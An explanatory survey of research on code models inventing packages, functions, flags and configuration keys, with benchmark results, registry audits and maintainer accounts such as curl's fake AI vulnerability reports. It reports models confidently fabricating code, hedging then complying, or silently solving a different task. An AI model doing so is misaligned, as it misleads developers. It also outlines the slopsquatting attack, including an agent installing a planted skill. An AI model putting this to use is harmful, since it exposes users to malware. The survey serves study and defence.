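GitHub Actions runs tasks such as building and testing a program whenever its code changes. Developers describe these tasks in YAML, a text format that Docker Compose and Kubernetes also use. For *Can LLMs Write CI?*, Ghaleb and Rathnayake (2025) collected 1,318 descriptions and matching files from the official documentation and asked six models to write each file from its description. GPT-4o came closest to the reference files, but matched them exactly in only 3% of cases. This figure understates how well the models did, since a file can differ from the reference and still work.

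Ghaleb and Rathnayake also read 90 of GPT-4o's files. The model left out something the description mentioned, such as caching, or added something it didn't, more often than it wrote invalid YAML. A typical addition was a step that downloads the project's code with `actions/checkout@v4`. They call such additions hallucinations, but `actions/checkout` exists and most workflows need it. GPT-4o seems to have reproduced the usual pattern where the task called for something narrower. The researchers did not count nonexistent keys separately.

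Kubernetes manages containers across many machines and has official schemas for its configuration files. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) tested whether models could repair faulty files without breaking them. A repair counted only if the file matched the schema and three checking tools found nothing wrong. Given just the file, GPT-5.4 corrected 44.38% of the faults, and 30.49% of its results could not be parsed. When the prompt also named the type of fault, it corrected 89.90%, and only 1.83% of its results could not be parsed. With that prompt, it also introduced 519 new faults into files that had originally contained 13,495.

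The tools check for insecure or incomplete settings, such as a missing memory limit, so most of the new faults are not inventions. The counts of new faults may also be unreliable, because the paper gives the same number for its first and third conditions for five of the six models, and numbers that differ by one for GPT-5.4. This looks like a copying error. The study provides stronger evidence that a current model can usually edit a Kubernetes file and keep it valid than that it can write an unfamiliar resource from scratch.

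Nekrasov and colleagues review several earlier systems for Ansible, which configures servers by running a list of tasks. In one system, several models worked together on the scripts, but the results still contained hallucinations and syntax errors. According to another entry in the review, models had particular difficulty with less documented formats and nested structures. Neither description includes a count of invented options.

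None of these audits covers the settings files of ordinary applications, such as a web framework or a database. The Terraform results are the closest guide, but Terraform rejects unsupported arguments, while many applications ignore unknown keys. An audit that starts from error messages would therefore miss invented keys in those applications' settings files.

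## Tests with packages, flags and functions that do not exist

Researchers who audit generated code have to work out whether a rejected name was invented, outdated or misplaced. They can avoid this problem by asking for something that does not exist. Nobody has published an npm package called `express-fastrouter`, so if a developer asks for code that uses it, every line that calls it is invented. The right response is to point out that the package does not exist and perhaps suggest a real one.

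A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such questions. To catch this, researchers add controls, which are similar requests that a model can fulfil.

Dasu and colleagues followed this design in their study of impossible requests. They wrote 270 such requests and 91 controls in six programming languages. The impossible requests fall into three groups:

- theoretical impossibilities, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory
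- plausible names that do not exist, including packages, standard library functions, compiler flags and versions
- a mixed group, with misspelled names of real packages, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, altered textbook exercises and open tasks that contain no false name

Each request came with a short note explaining the catch. The controls changed as little of the request as possible, for example by replacing a nonexistent Rust package with a real one that does the same job. The researchers put all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and collected one answer per request from each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the 6,137 responses with access to the notes.

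### How often the models went along

The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, such as correcting a misspelled package name. The rate of ungrounded answers ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama-7B.

Only one of the 1,547 responses to controls was a wrongful refusal, so the refusals were not a sign of general caution. When a model refused, it had nearly always detected a real problem, but the models missed most of the problems.

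*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found a similar pattern outside programming in a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something nonexistent, and wrongly declined 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Comparable small models made up answers much less often, about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so a rate that high is not inevitable at that size.

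A model used as the grader may miss the same errors as the models it grades. To check for this, one of Dasu's team labelled 138 responses by hand and agreed with the grader on 94% of them. Most of the eight disagreements concerned controls where a model had used a real package but invented a function in it, such as `Jose.JWS.sign` in the package `jose`. In five of the eight, the grader recorded a hallucination and the human recorded a correct answer, so the grader may have been stricter about invented functions. The overall rates look reliable, but a small difference between two models could depend on how such responses were graded.

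### What larger models learn

The table shows the share of ungrounded answers by model size, in billions of parameters. A crate is a Rust package.

| Model size | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent names | npm packages and crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and over | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models are much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but the improvement is smaller for nonexistent names. This is probably because textbooks and lecture notes repeatedly explain well-known impossibility results, whereas hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist. A model could only infer that a package does not exist from never having seen its name, but it has also rarely or never seen the names of many real packages.

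For npm packages and crates, the improvement among the largest models comes entirely from MiniMax-M3, which gave ungrounded answers to 50% of these requests. The other four average about 94%, slightly worse than the middle group. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave ungrounded answers to all 22 requests.

The size groups also differ in age, with the four smallest models dating from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The researchers also ran every model up to 32B in a compressed form. The best comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a family and a training recipe. Both gave ungrounded answers to 46% of the impossible requests overall, and to 79% and 80% of those with plausible nonexistent names. This supports the view that size alone does little to prevent ungrounded answers about such names.

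Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably help either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, gave ungrounded answers to 68% of the impossible requests, against 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which answers directly. MiniMax-M3 also reasons at length and had the best result, but it reached its output limit before answering 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 controls. With a limit eight times as high, it still failed to answer five of them. The researchers counted most of these unanswered requests as hallucinations, which raised the model's hallucination rate by about five points.

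### Misspelled names and fictional ones

The models gave ungrounded answers to 14% of the prompts with a misspelled package name, but to 94% of those with a fictional npm package. A misspelling of `requests`, a very popular Python package, is close to a name that appears many times in the training data, so the model can recognise and correct it. A fictional name made of ordinary words looks like thousands of real names but is not a near match for any common one.

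The rate for fictional names also varied a lot between languages:

| Nonexistent item | All 17 models | Five largest |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI package (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Each row covers at most 20 requests, so some of the variation may come from how convincing the invented names happened to be. Overall, the choice of request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of model explained 15%. Eleven requests fooled all 17 models and ten fooled none.

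### An invented compiler flag

The test's example closest to a configuration property is a compiler flag, a named setting that a developer passes to the program that translates source code. One request was to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, supposedly a Rust compiler flag that turns on a "hardened runtime". The flag does not exist, but 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. gpt-oss 120B wrote that the flag was unstable and needed the nightly toolchain, Rust's daily preview version, and gave installation commands and a table of symptoms and fixes.

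Real Rust flags that begin with `-Z` are unstable and need the nightly toolchain. The model applied this correct general rule to a flag that does not exist, so a developer who knows Rust might find the explanation especially convincing.

The Rust compiler rejects unknown flags, so the developer would find out on the first attempt that the flag doesn't exist. If a program ignores unknown keys in its settings file, the developer could go on believing that a security feature was on. None of the benchmark's 24 categories covers settings files, so the rate for configuration properties remains unmeasured.

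### Confident fabrication and hedged compliance

Dasu and colleagues also sorted the ungrounded answers by how the model behaved. In 66%, it presented the code as correct without any caveat, which they call confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, added the nonexistent crate `regex_jit` to a project's list of dependencies at version 0.1.0, with a comment describing how it worked.

In another 19% of answers, the model said what it was asked to use might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The researchers call this hedged compliance and count it as hallucination. In 13%, the model solved a different task without saying so. The remaining answers were mostly placeholders, repeated text or blank.

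Hedged compliance, which was counted as hallucination, makes up about 10% of the responses to impossible requests. Counting it as refusal would have changed the main result from 54% hallucination and 31% refusal to about 44% and 41%. A developer who reads the warning is much better off than one who gets none, but can still copy the invented code, and an automated tool may extract the code and discard the warning.

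Hedged compliance was more common in better models. It made up 4% of the ungrounded answers from the two oldest models, CodeLlama-7B and CodeGemma-7B, and 29% of those from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. The researchers suggest that models learn to detect a suspect request before they learn to adjust their answers to it. This would fit the finding that models can have internal signals of unfamiliar names that barely affect their answers. The evidence is tentative, because the grader and the human labeller agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time.

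Ungrounded answers can also be classified by where the error would show up. In 47% of all ungrounded answers, the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, so the developer's tools would normally catch the error. In 43%, the code could run and uses only real names, but a comment, a function name or the explanation describes it incorrectly.

The second figure is less relevant to invented API details than it looks, because about three-quarters of those false claims came from theoretical impossibilities. For plausible nonexistent names alone, the shares were 77% and 18%. In the 18%, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Such code would pass a check that every package and function exists.

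### How the wording changes the answer

Each request in the benchmark used one of ten framings. The rate of ungrounded answers was highest when the request sounded like routine work (64% for "For our internal docs, write a short example" and 63% for modernising a service) and lowest when it sounded like a person asking a question (44% for a "quick question" and 43% for someone learning the language). Requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead had rates in between, so pressure does not seem to be the main factor.

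The gap between the documentation framing and the two question framings is 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 34. Each request appeared with only one framing, so the groups also contained different tasks. The order of the framings stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the category of request. Wording probably matters, but 21 points is a rough estimate of its effect.

*Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) is based on the kinds of questions developers ask. According to Dasu and colleagues, the paper showed that misspelled names and requests with a future date lead models to invent imports. The effect of dates is unsurprising because new libraries are scarce in training data.

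In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used similar wording in some requests, such as asking for "the newest and most capable library" for a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 300 Python requests and up to two attempts at each. An automatic detector flagged a suspect package in both attempts for 0% to 10% of requests in routine categories, but for 40% to 73% in categories designed to make the model invent one.

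These percentages overstate both the amount of invention and the effect of wording. Half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, and the detector flagged them because their registry entries looked suspicious. The other half included `pkg-resources`, which corresponds to a real module long distributed with `setuptools`. The routine and provocative requests also differed in more than their wording, since a routine data-processing script needs only well-known packages however the developer asks for it.

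Asking about the same thing in different ways gives a cleaner comparison. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, mostly from medicine, science, law and public events. They kept only those that never occurred in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. When they asked six open models whether a term or name existed, the models treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When they asked what it meant, the rate was 33.4%.

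For a developer, this suggests asking "Does Docker Compose have a restart policy called `on-crash`?" before asking for a file that uses it. Asking first invites the model to say no, because the question doesn't assume that the policy exists, as the request does. PhantomBench has no software category, so the size of the benefit for API names is unknown.

Telling the model to look for errors can help more. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) damaged the descriptions of programming exercises by deleting necessary information or adding misleading comments and hints. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pointed out the fault in 23% of cases without prompting and in 81% when told to check the premises. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the rates were 12% and 71%. However, the faults were not invented names, and the study did not measure how often the instruction made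 a model object to a sound description.

Generating many solutions and testing them is less promising if the model still believes a false premise. In *Verification Trap* (2026), false premises lowered the share of correct first solutions for every model and benchmark tested. Using tests to pick the best of 64 solutions did not remove the loss, and the tests were worse at exposing wrong solutions when the premise was false.

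### Accepting a false name and inventing one

In most of these experiments, the user supplies the false name, so part of the model's error is accepting that the package exists before inventing details about it. In other cases, a developer describes a task and the model invents a function itself. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, call these two kinds of package invention "induced" and "natural". In their tests of 11 models, the induced rate was nearly double the natural rate, though the induced rate came from few attempts.

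Accepting the name is often reasonable, because most developers who mention a package are working with it, and it may be private or newer than the model's training data. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't establish that a package doesn't exist. But a model has no basis for describing an unfamiliar package's options, so the best answer is usually to call the package unfamiliar and request its documentation. If someone registered `express-fastrouter` tomorrow, the package would exist, but the functions the models had made up for it would almost certainly still be wrong.

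The 54% figure therefore does not show how often models invent names in everyday work. When the prompt contains no false name, the rate of invented packages is far lower, between 3.6% and 5.0% for the frontier models tested in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

The study by Dasu and colleagues gives some evidence on spontaneous invention, because its controls were ordinary requests. The models produced ungrounded content in 5% of their responses to these controls. One control asked for Java code that keeps several computers in agreement, and MiniMax-M3 used two standard library methods that do not exist, `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` and `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`. The second is arguably misplaced, since Java does have a `shutdownNow` method in `ExecutorService`.

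Models that accepted more false names also tended to invent more on the controls, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers conclude that the test measures a general tendency to fabricate. That seems partly right, but the correlation is based on 17 models, and the old, small ones do badly on both measures. MiniMax-M3 is an exception, with the lowest rate on impossible requests and 9% on controls. Nearly all of that 9% seems to be unfinished answers.

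Jung and Gonen compared how models respond to nonexistent concepts and to real but rare ones, and concluded that nonexistent concepts can stand in for rare ones. If this also holds for software, a model that readily describes a fictional package will probably also guess at the details of an obscure real one.

### Closed models

Dasu and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which companies offer only as a service. The available results for these models come from tests less specific to software.

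Arena, which ranks AI models, published results from early 2026 for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models graded how often each model clearly rejected the question:

| Model | Clear rejection |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

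Closed models range from almost complete acceptance to almost complete rejection. Extra reasoning again did not reliably help, and it made several model families worse. Arena suggests that training a model to solve whatever problem it is given may teach it to construct an answer instead of questioning the problem.

The ranking is less informative about invented API names, because the questions combine real terms in meaningless ways. A model that understands the terms can catch the nonsense, but a fictional package gives it much less information to judge by. All 100 questions are nonsensical, so the test can't penalise a model that objects too often. The top-ranked model was also one of the three graders.

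*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's own tests from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes it as less likely than earlier models to make up inputs it was never given. However, on factual questions without access to sources, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right and more wrong answers.

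The strongest closed models would therefore probably catch more of Dasu's fictional packages than most of the 17 open models did. How many more is uncertain, because the open models did worst on the kind of name that these other tests leave out.

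## Large-scale counts of invented package names

Package names are the easiest invented details to count, because a program can check whether thousands of them are in the registry in an hour. Checking a function or a parameter requires the right version of the right library, and some configuration formats have no complete list of valid keys. Researchers have used registry lookups to count the package names that models invent in response to ordinary programming requests, which contain no planted false names.

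### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half of the requests were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers read its install commands and asked the model that wrote it. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

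Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. Size may explain much of this gap, because most of the open models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and they ran in compressed form.

The researchers also checked whether the invented names belonged to packages that had since been deleted. They found 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were no longer there. Only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names (0.17%) were among them, so deletion explains almost none of the invented names. The same can't be assumed for functions and parameters, which maintainers rename and remove while the package stays in place. A much larger share of the invented Python names, 8.7%, were real JavaScript packages, so the models sometimes took a real name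 from the wrong language.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Aleksandr Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, supersedes the earlier versions, whose higher rates still circulate.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
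|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned, but it had the fewest answers containing an invented package. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, so fewer of its answers could contain one.

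The rates are close to those of the GPT models in 2024, but the comparison is too rough to show that models made no progress in two years. Spracklen's team asked the models to list packages, while Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines. Churilov also removed several kinds of false alarm that the 2024 count may still include. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

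Churilov also concludes that the gap between leading open and commercial models has disappeared. This conclusion rests on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study. Stronger models have come out since, and the replication did not cover agents that can look up packages.

### When correct code counts as an invention

A registry lookup is only useful if the researcher knows which words in a program are package names. A Python program may contain the line `from PIL import Image`, but the package that supplies `PIL` is called Pillow. Researchers who look up import names as though they were package names can mistakenly count correct code as containing an invented package.

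The largest error in earlier versions of Churilov's paper was counting correct import names of real packages as invented. Version 4 removed 189 such mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, along with 51 whose package already existed when the model answered and 44 whose name no registry would accept. This left the model with 1,098 invented mentions. The corrections lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

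Version 4 keeps an import name as a possible invention if a model also used it in an install command. A wrong name matters there because the command downloads whatever has exactly that name. For each package that exists, version 4 also compares the creation date with the time of the answer, because a package registered after the answer was still an invention when the model named it.

The count of inventions probably still includes some real packages, because the list that matches import names to packages covers about 1,157 common names and can miss unusual ones. These errors would mostly involve little-known packages, so they could make the invention rate for rare packages look higher than it is.

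Raj and Sahu's automatic detector had a similar problem. Its first version searched whole answers, including the prose, and flagged ordinary words such as "github" as packages. It gave up on 79% of requests because it kept finding suspect names. After the researchers restricted the search to code and added a list of 24 import names, it gave up on about 30% of a partly different set of requests.

Even the improved version seems to have flagged correct code. Of its 179 warnings, 36 were for `pil`, 10 for `faiss` and 4 for `tabula`. All three are the normal import names of real packages (Pillow, `faiss-cpu` and `tabula-py`), but PyPI also has other packages under those names, so the detector checked the wrong packages.

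The same clash of names can mislead a developer. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py` instead. If a model recommends `tabula` for PDFs, a count of missing packages would not include the error, because the package exists.

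### The Rust figure

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports that 22.23% of 48,494 crate names in code from six models did not exist. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus.

The true share of invented crates is probably much lower. The study's own analysis found that 45.47% of the supposed inventions were modules, which are named parts inside a crate or the standard library. One was `thread`, which a correct Rust program can import from the standard library before calling `thread::spawn`. The study's extraction rules would apparently record it as a crate. Five of the ten most frequent "crates" are standard Rust names, such as `HashSet`, with a stray letter t in front. The t appears to be from a tab character that the extraction software misread.

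Model size made almost no difference to the rate, which was about 20% for Qwen2.5-Coder with both 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little Rust for extra size to help. One would also expect a flat rate if the count mostly picked up normal features of Rust code. In an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues, between 0.22% and 43% of Rust prompts led to an invented crate, depending on the model.

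### Whether smaller and newer ecosystems fare worse

If rarity in training causes invention, models should invent more packages in languages with less public code. The table compares invention rates in three languages. The rates are comparable only within a column, because Krishna and colleagues measured the share of prompts that produced an invented package, while the other two studies measured the share of package names that were invented.

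| Language | Code in The Stack, a training collection | Packages in the registry, January 2025 | Spracklen and colleagues | Krishna and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 480 GB | 3.39 million | 21.3% | 14.73% | 1.67% to 2.93% |
| Python | 190 GB | 605,000 | 15.8% | 23.14% | 4.38% to 5.95% |
| Rust | 40 GB | 170,000 | not tested | 24.74% | not tested |

The evidence for an effect of rarity is weak. JavaScript had a higher rate of invented package names than Python in the first study and a lower one in the other two. Rust has by far the least code of the three languages, but its rate was higher than Python's for only six of the 11 models in Krishna's study.

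Registry size also complicates the comparison. Krishna and colleagues point out that a made-up name is more likely to exist by chance in a registry with millions of entries. The JavaScript rates may therefore be low partly because models' guesses more often match a real package, possibly one unrelated to the task.

Comparing recent and older topics within the same languages is more informative. Half of the prompts by Spracklen's team concern questions and packages that were popular in 2023, and half concern older favourites. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented more Python packages for the 2023 topics. Churilov's models showed the same gap in 2026, when those topics were no longer new. The pooled rates were 3.10% for the 2023 topics and 2.28% for the older ones on Stack Overflow questions, and 5.44% and 4.79% on tasks written from package descriptions. This fits the idea that models need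 many examples, since the older favourites have had more time to appear in public text. However, the gap is small, and the tasks may differ in other ways.

Agent skills are newer than any of these ecosystems, as Anthropic published the standard for them in December 2025. A skill is a small bundle of written instructions that teaches an AI agent to do one task, and agents can download skills from public registries. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 12 configurations of models and agents to recommend skills for 15,000 requests. Depending on the configuration, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the skills named did not exist.

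These figures count each different name once, however often a model recommends it, so they look far worse than the package rates. If an agent recommends one real skill 95 times and five invented ones once each, only 5% of its recommendations are invented, but five of the six different names (83%) are.

The rates are still high even though most of the configurations could search the web. A search for a plausible skill name usually finds pages about the task it describes, which an agent can mistake for proof that the skill exists. Even an agent that rarely named a skill was unreliable when it did. Claude Code named none for 90.9% of the requests, but 34.6% of the names it gave were invented.

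Most of the models finished training before the standard came out, so its newness is an obvious explanation for the invented names. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs to January 2026. Without web search, it invented 36.7% of its names. It had only one month of public examples to learn from, so the study can't separate newness from rarity.

Skill names are also hard to guess. For a skill named `retellai-common-errors`, one model tried several endings about troubleshooting, fixing and debugging. All of these endings described the skill well, but the model never tried `common-errors`.

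The models could not tell real skill names from invented ones either. When Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether a name existed, the models rejected about 90% of all names and were 51% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar test with Python packages, Spracklen and colleagues found that three of four models identified their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. This difference is consistent with recognition depending on having seen the real names often.

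### The same wrong name again

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented package names recur by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%.

The split fits the earlier contrast between guesses that vary from one attempt to the next and guesses, like `timeout`, that a model repeats nearly every time.

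Different models sometimes invent the same names, and a few shared names can account for many of the mentions. Most names in the 2024 study were not shared, with 81% invented by only one of the 16 models. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, yet they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%.

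Some of these shared errors seem to come from conventions that the models learned from the same public text. Four of the 104 names belong to Ember, a JavaScript framework. For example, programs can import `@ember/service`, but it comes inside Ember's main package and is not available separately. Models that list it as a package are using a real import name as a package name. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a registered package.

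### Slopsquatting

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word slopsquatting and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it in 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). In this attack, someone asks models for help with common tasks, notes which nonexistent packages they keep suggesting, and registers one of those names with malicious code for users to install. Persistent names are the most useful to the attacker, and a name that several models suggest can expose the users of all of them.

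The attack takes little effort because PyPI and npm do not review first-time uploads. But *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) notes that registries have logs of requests for missing packages, which could help them find the names at risk.

Developers install packages whose names models invented. The security company Aikido reports that a researcher named Lanyado registered a harmless package under one such name, `huggingface-cli`. The package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, an Aikido researcher registered `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, after finding that AI agents were already trying to run it.

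Churilov's paper gives the best estimate of how often someone registers an invented name. Of the 2,282 names, 25 (about 1%) appeared in a registry within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names.

Churilov's list of names shared by all five models was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names encourages attacks. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names in the final set and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. A stricter comparison with similar unpublished names also found no effect, although the data are consistent with a rise of up to 2.5 percentage points. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy was downloaded only 20 times.

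A more immediate concern is that the models suggested at least 23 packages that had once contained malware and that the registries had since removed or replaced. Attackers have long registered names similar to those of popular packages to catch typing errors, and models may arrive at the same names independently, so the overlap does not mean that the attackers got the names from a model.

Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes a campaign in which attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. The packages had plausible names of the kind models invent, but a plausible name alone does not show that any model had suggested it.

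With skills, the agent that recommends a name may also install it. Yuan and colleagues published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented. In an isolated test, Claude Code recommended the skill again and, when told to install it, found and installed the one the researchers had published.

### Functions and configuration keys

The package rates do not measure how often models invent functions or configuration keys. In all the package studies, a program that imports only real packages counts as free of inventions, even if it passes the invented option `sort_values=True` to `json.dumps`. Invented options are probably more common than invented packages, since most options appear less often in public code than the packages they belong to. The many failures in CloudAPIBench, where every library was real, also suggest this.

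Repetition probably carries over to parameter names, since a model generates them by the same calculation as package names, but none of the package studies tested this.

Invented package names and invented parameters carry different security risks. An outsider can register a package under an invented name but cannot add a parameter to somebody else's library, so an invented parameter usually causes an error or has no effect. Some configuration values are exceptions because they name something to download. For example, the `image` property in a Docker Compose file can name a container image in a public registry, and an attacker could publish an image under an invented name.

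Researchers could count invented configuration keys in much the same way wherever a format has a strict schema. They would also need to check each key's position, or they would count misplaced keys as invented, as the Terraform audit probably did.

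## Reports from developers and maintainers

Most of the evidence on how invented details affect the people who receive them comes from blog posts by developers and maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software), along with a few surveys. Benchmarks and audits measure how often models invent details, not what happens afterward. People usually write about a case because it is striking, so their accounts are good evidence that a problem can occur but not of how common it is.

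### A feature that ChatGPT made up

The website Soundslice turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can edit and play back. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes finding uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. He was puzzled for weeks before he tried ChatGPT himself. ChatGPT told him to enter the tablature into Soundslice to hear it, but Soundslice had never been able to read tablature.

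The company considered posting disclaimers, but new users kept arriving with the same false expectation, so it built a tablature importer instead. Holovaty had ranked this near the bottom of the software he expected to write that year. He was happy to add something useful but felt forced into it by ChatGPT's answers, and he wondered whether a company should build features in response to misinformation.

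ChatGPT's invention of a website feature is similar to inventing a parameter. A music site that accepts tablature is easy to imagine, and so is a `sort_values` option. Holovaty doesn't say how many people were affected. He found out only because users uploaded the evidence to a system whose errors he reads. If ChatGPT had sent them to a nonexistent setting in a configuration file, he would probably have heard nothing.

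### Interfaces changed to match the guesses

Nikita Prokopov reports in *Gaslight-driven development* that Instant, a database for apps, had one function, `tx.update`, for both adding new records and changing existing ones. Models kept writing `tx.create` to add a record, so Instant's developers added `tx.create`.

Some programmers invite such guesses on purpose. In a Hacker News discussion of Holovaty's article, a programmer who posts as kragen describes asking a model to write code for an API without telling it how the API works. If the guess is better than the existing design, kragen changes the API so that the model's code runs. Kragen also shows models existing code and asks what it does, and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the API is confusing.

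Prokopov argues for adopting the guesses because models are trained on a vast number of other APIs, so they suggest the most obvious name, which most developers would also try first. He adds that developers who guess wrong tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the API's designer never learns of the problem. With a model, the designer can repeatedly see the API as a newcomer would.

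The objection to changing an API to match models' guesses is that it hands part of the design to a system that merely repeats what is common elsewhere. Prokopov concedes that the approach doesn't work for anything new and unusual, because models won't understand it. A repeated guess also isn't direct evidence of what users want, since a model would presumably write `tx.create` just as often if every Instant user were happy with `tx.update`.

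Adopting a guessed name seems to make sense mostly when the name has one obvious meaning and the software can already do what the name describes. Both were true of `tx.create`, so adding it took little work. Docker's developers would have a harder time with `on-crash`, because some users might expect a restart after any error and others only after a real crash. Accepting the invented Rust flag `-Zsecure-runtime` without building the security feature would be much worse than rejecting it.

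Where the name is clear, the change helps at once because existing models already write that name. In terms of the theory of guessable names, it raises the share of correct guesses without changing the model. But it helps only if developers find out what models are guessing, and code that uses the new name still fails on older versions of the software.

### False vulnerability reports at curl

Invented details also reach maintainers through bug reports. The best-documented case is curl, a tool and library that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. From 2019, the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has written about the results for years.

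One report from May 2025, evilginx's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory. It came with setup instructions, attack code and debugger output showing a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts from a talk by Stenberg that curl had no such function and that the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

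The name follows the pattern of other invented names. ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3 connections, and the rest of the name sensibly describes what the supposed function would do.

Many of the false reports, though, use real names but describe a flaw that does not exist. Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries by November 2025, and several titles refer to real functions, such as `strcpy` and `curl_url_set`. These reports are closer to cases where a model correctly names a function but makes a false claim about its behaviour. They take longer to dismiss, because a maintainer can search for a missing function in seconds but has to read the code to rule out a flaw.

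In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg (2024) describes a well-written report from December 2023. It claimed that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, could write past the end of a block of memory, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the problem, then questioned the reporter and got more invented claims. He closed the report the same day. He argues that better-looking false reports are worse because they take longer to reject.

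Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July 2025, each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight such reports had arrived in the previous week. Some members of the security team had only about three hours a week for curl.

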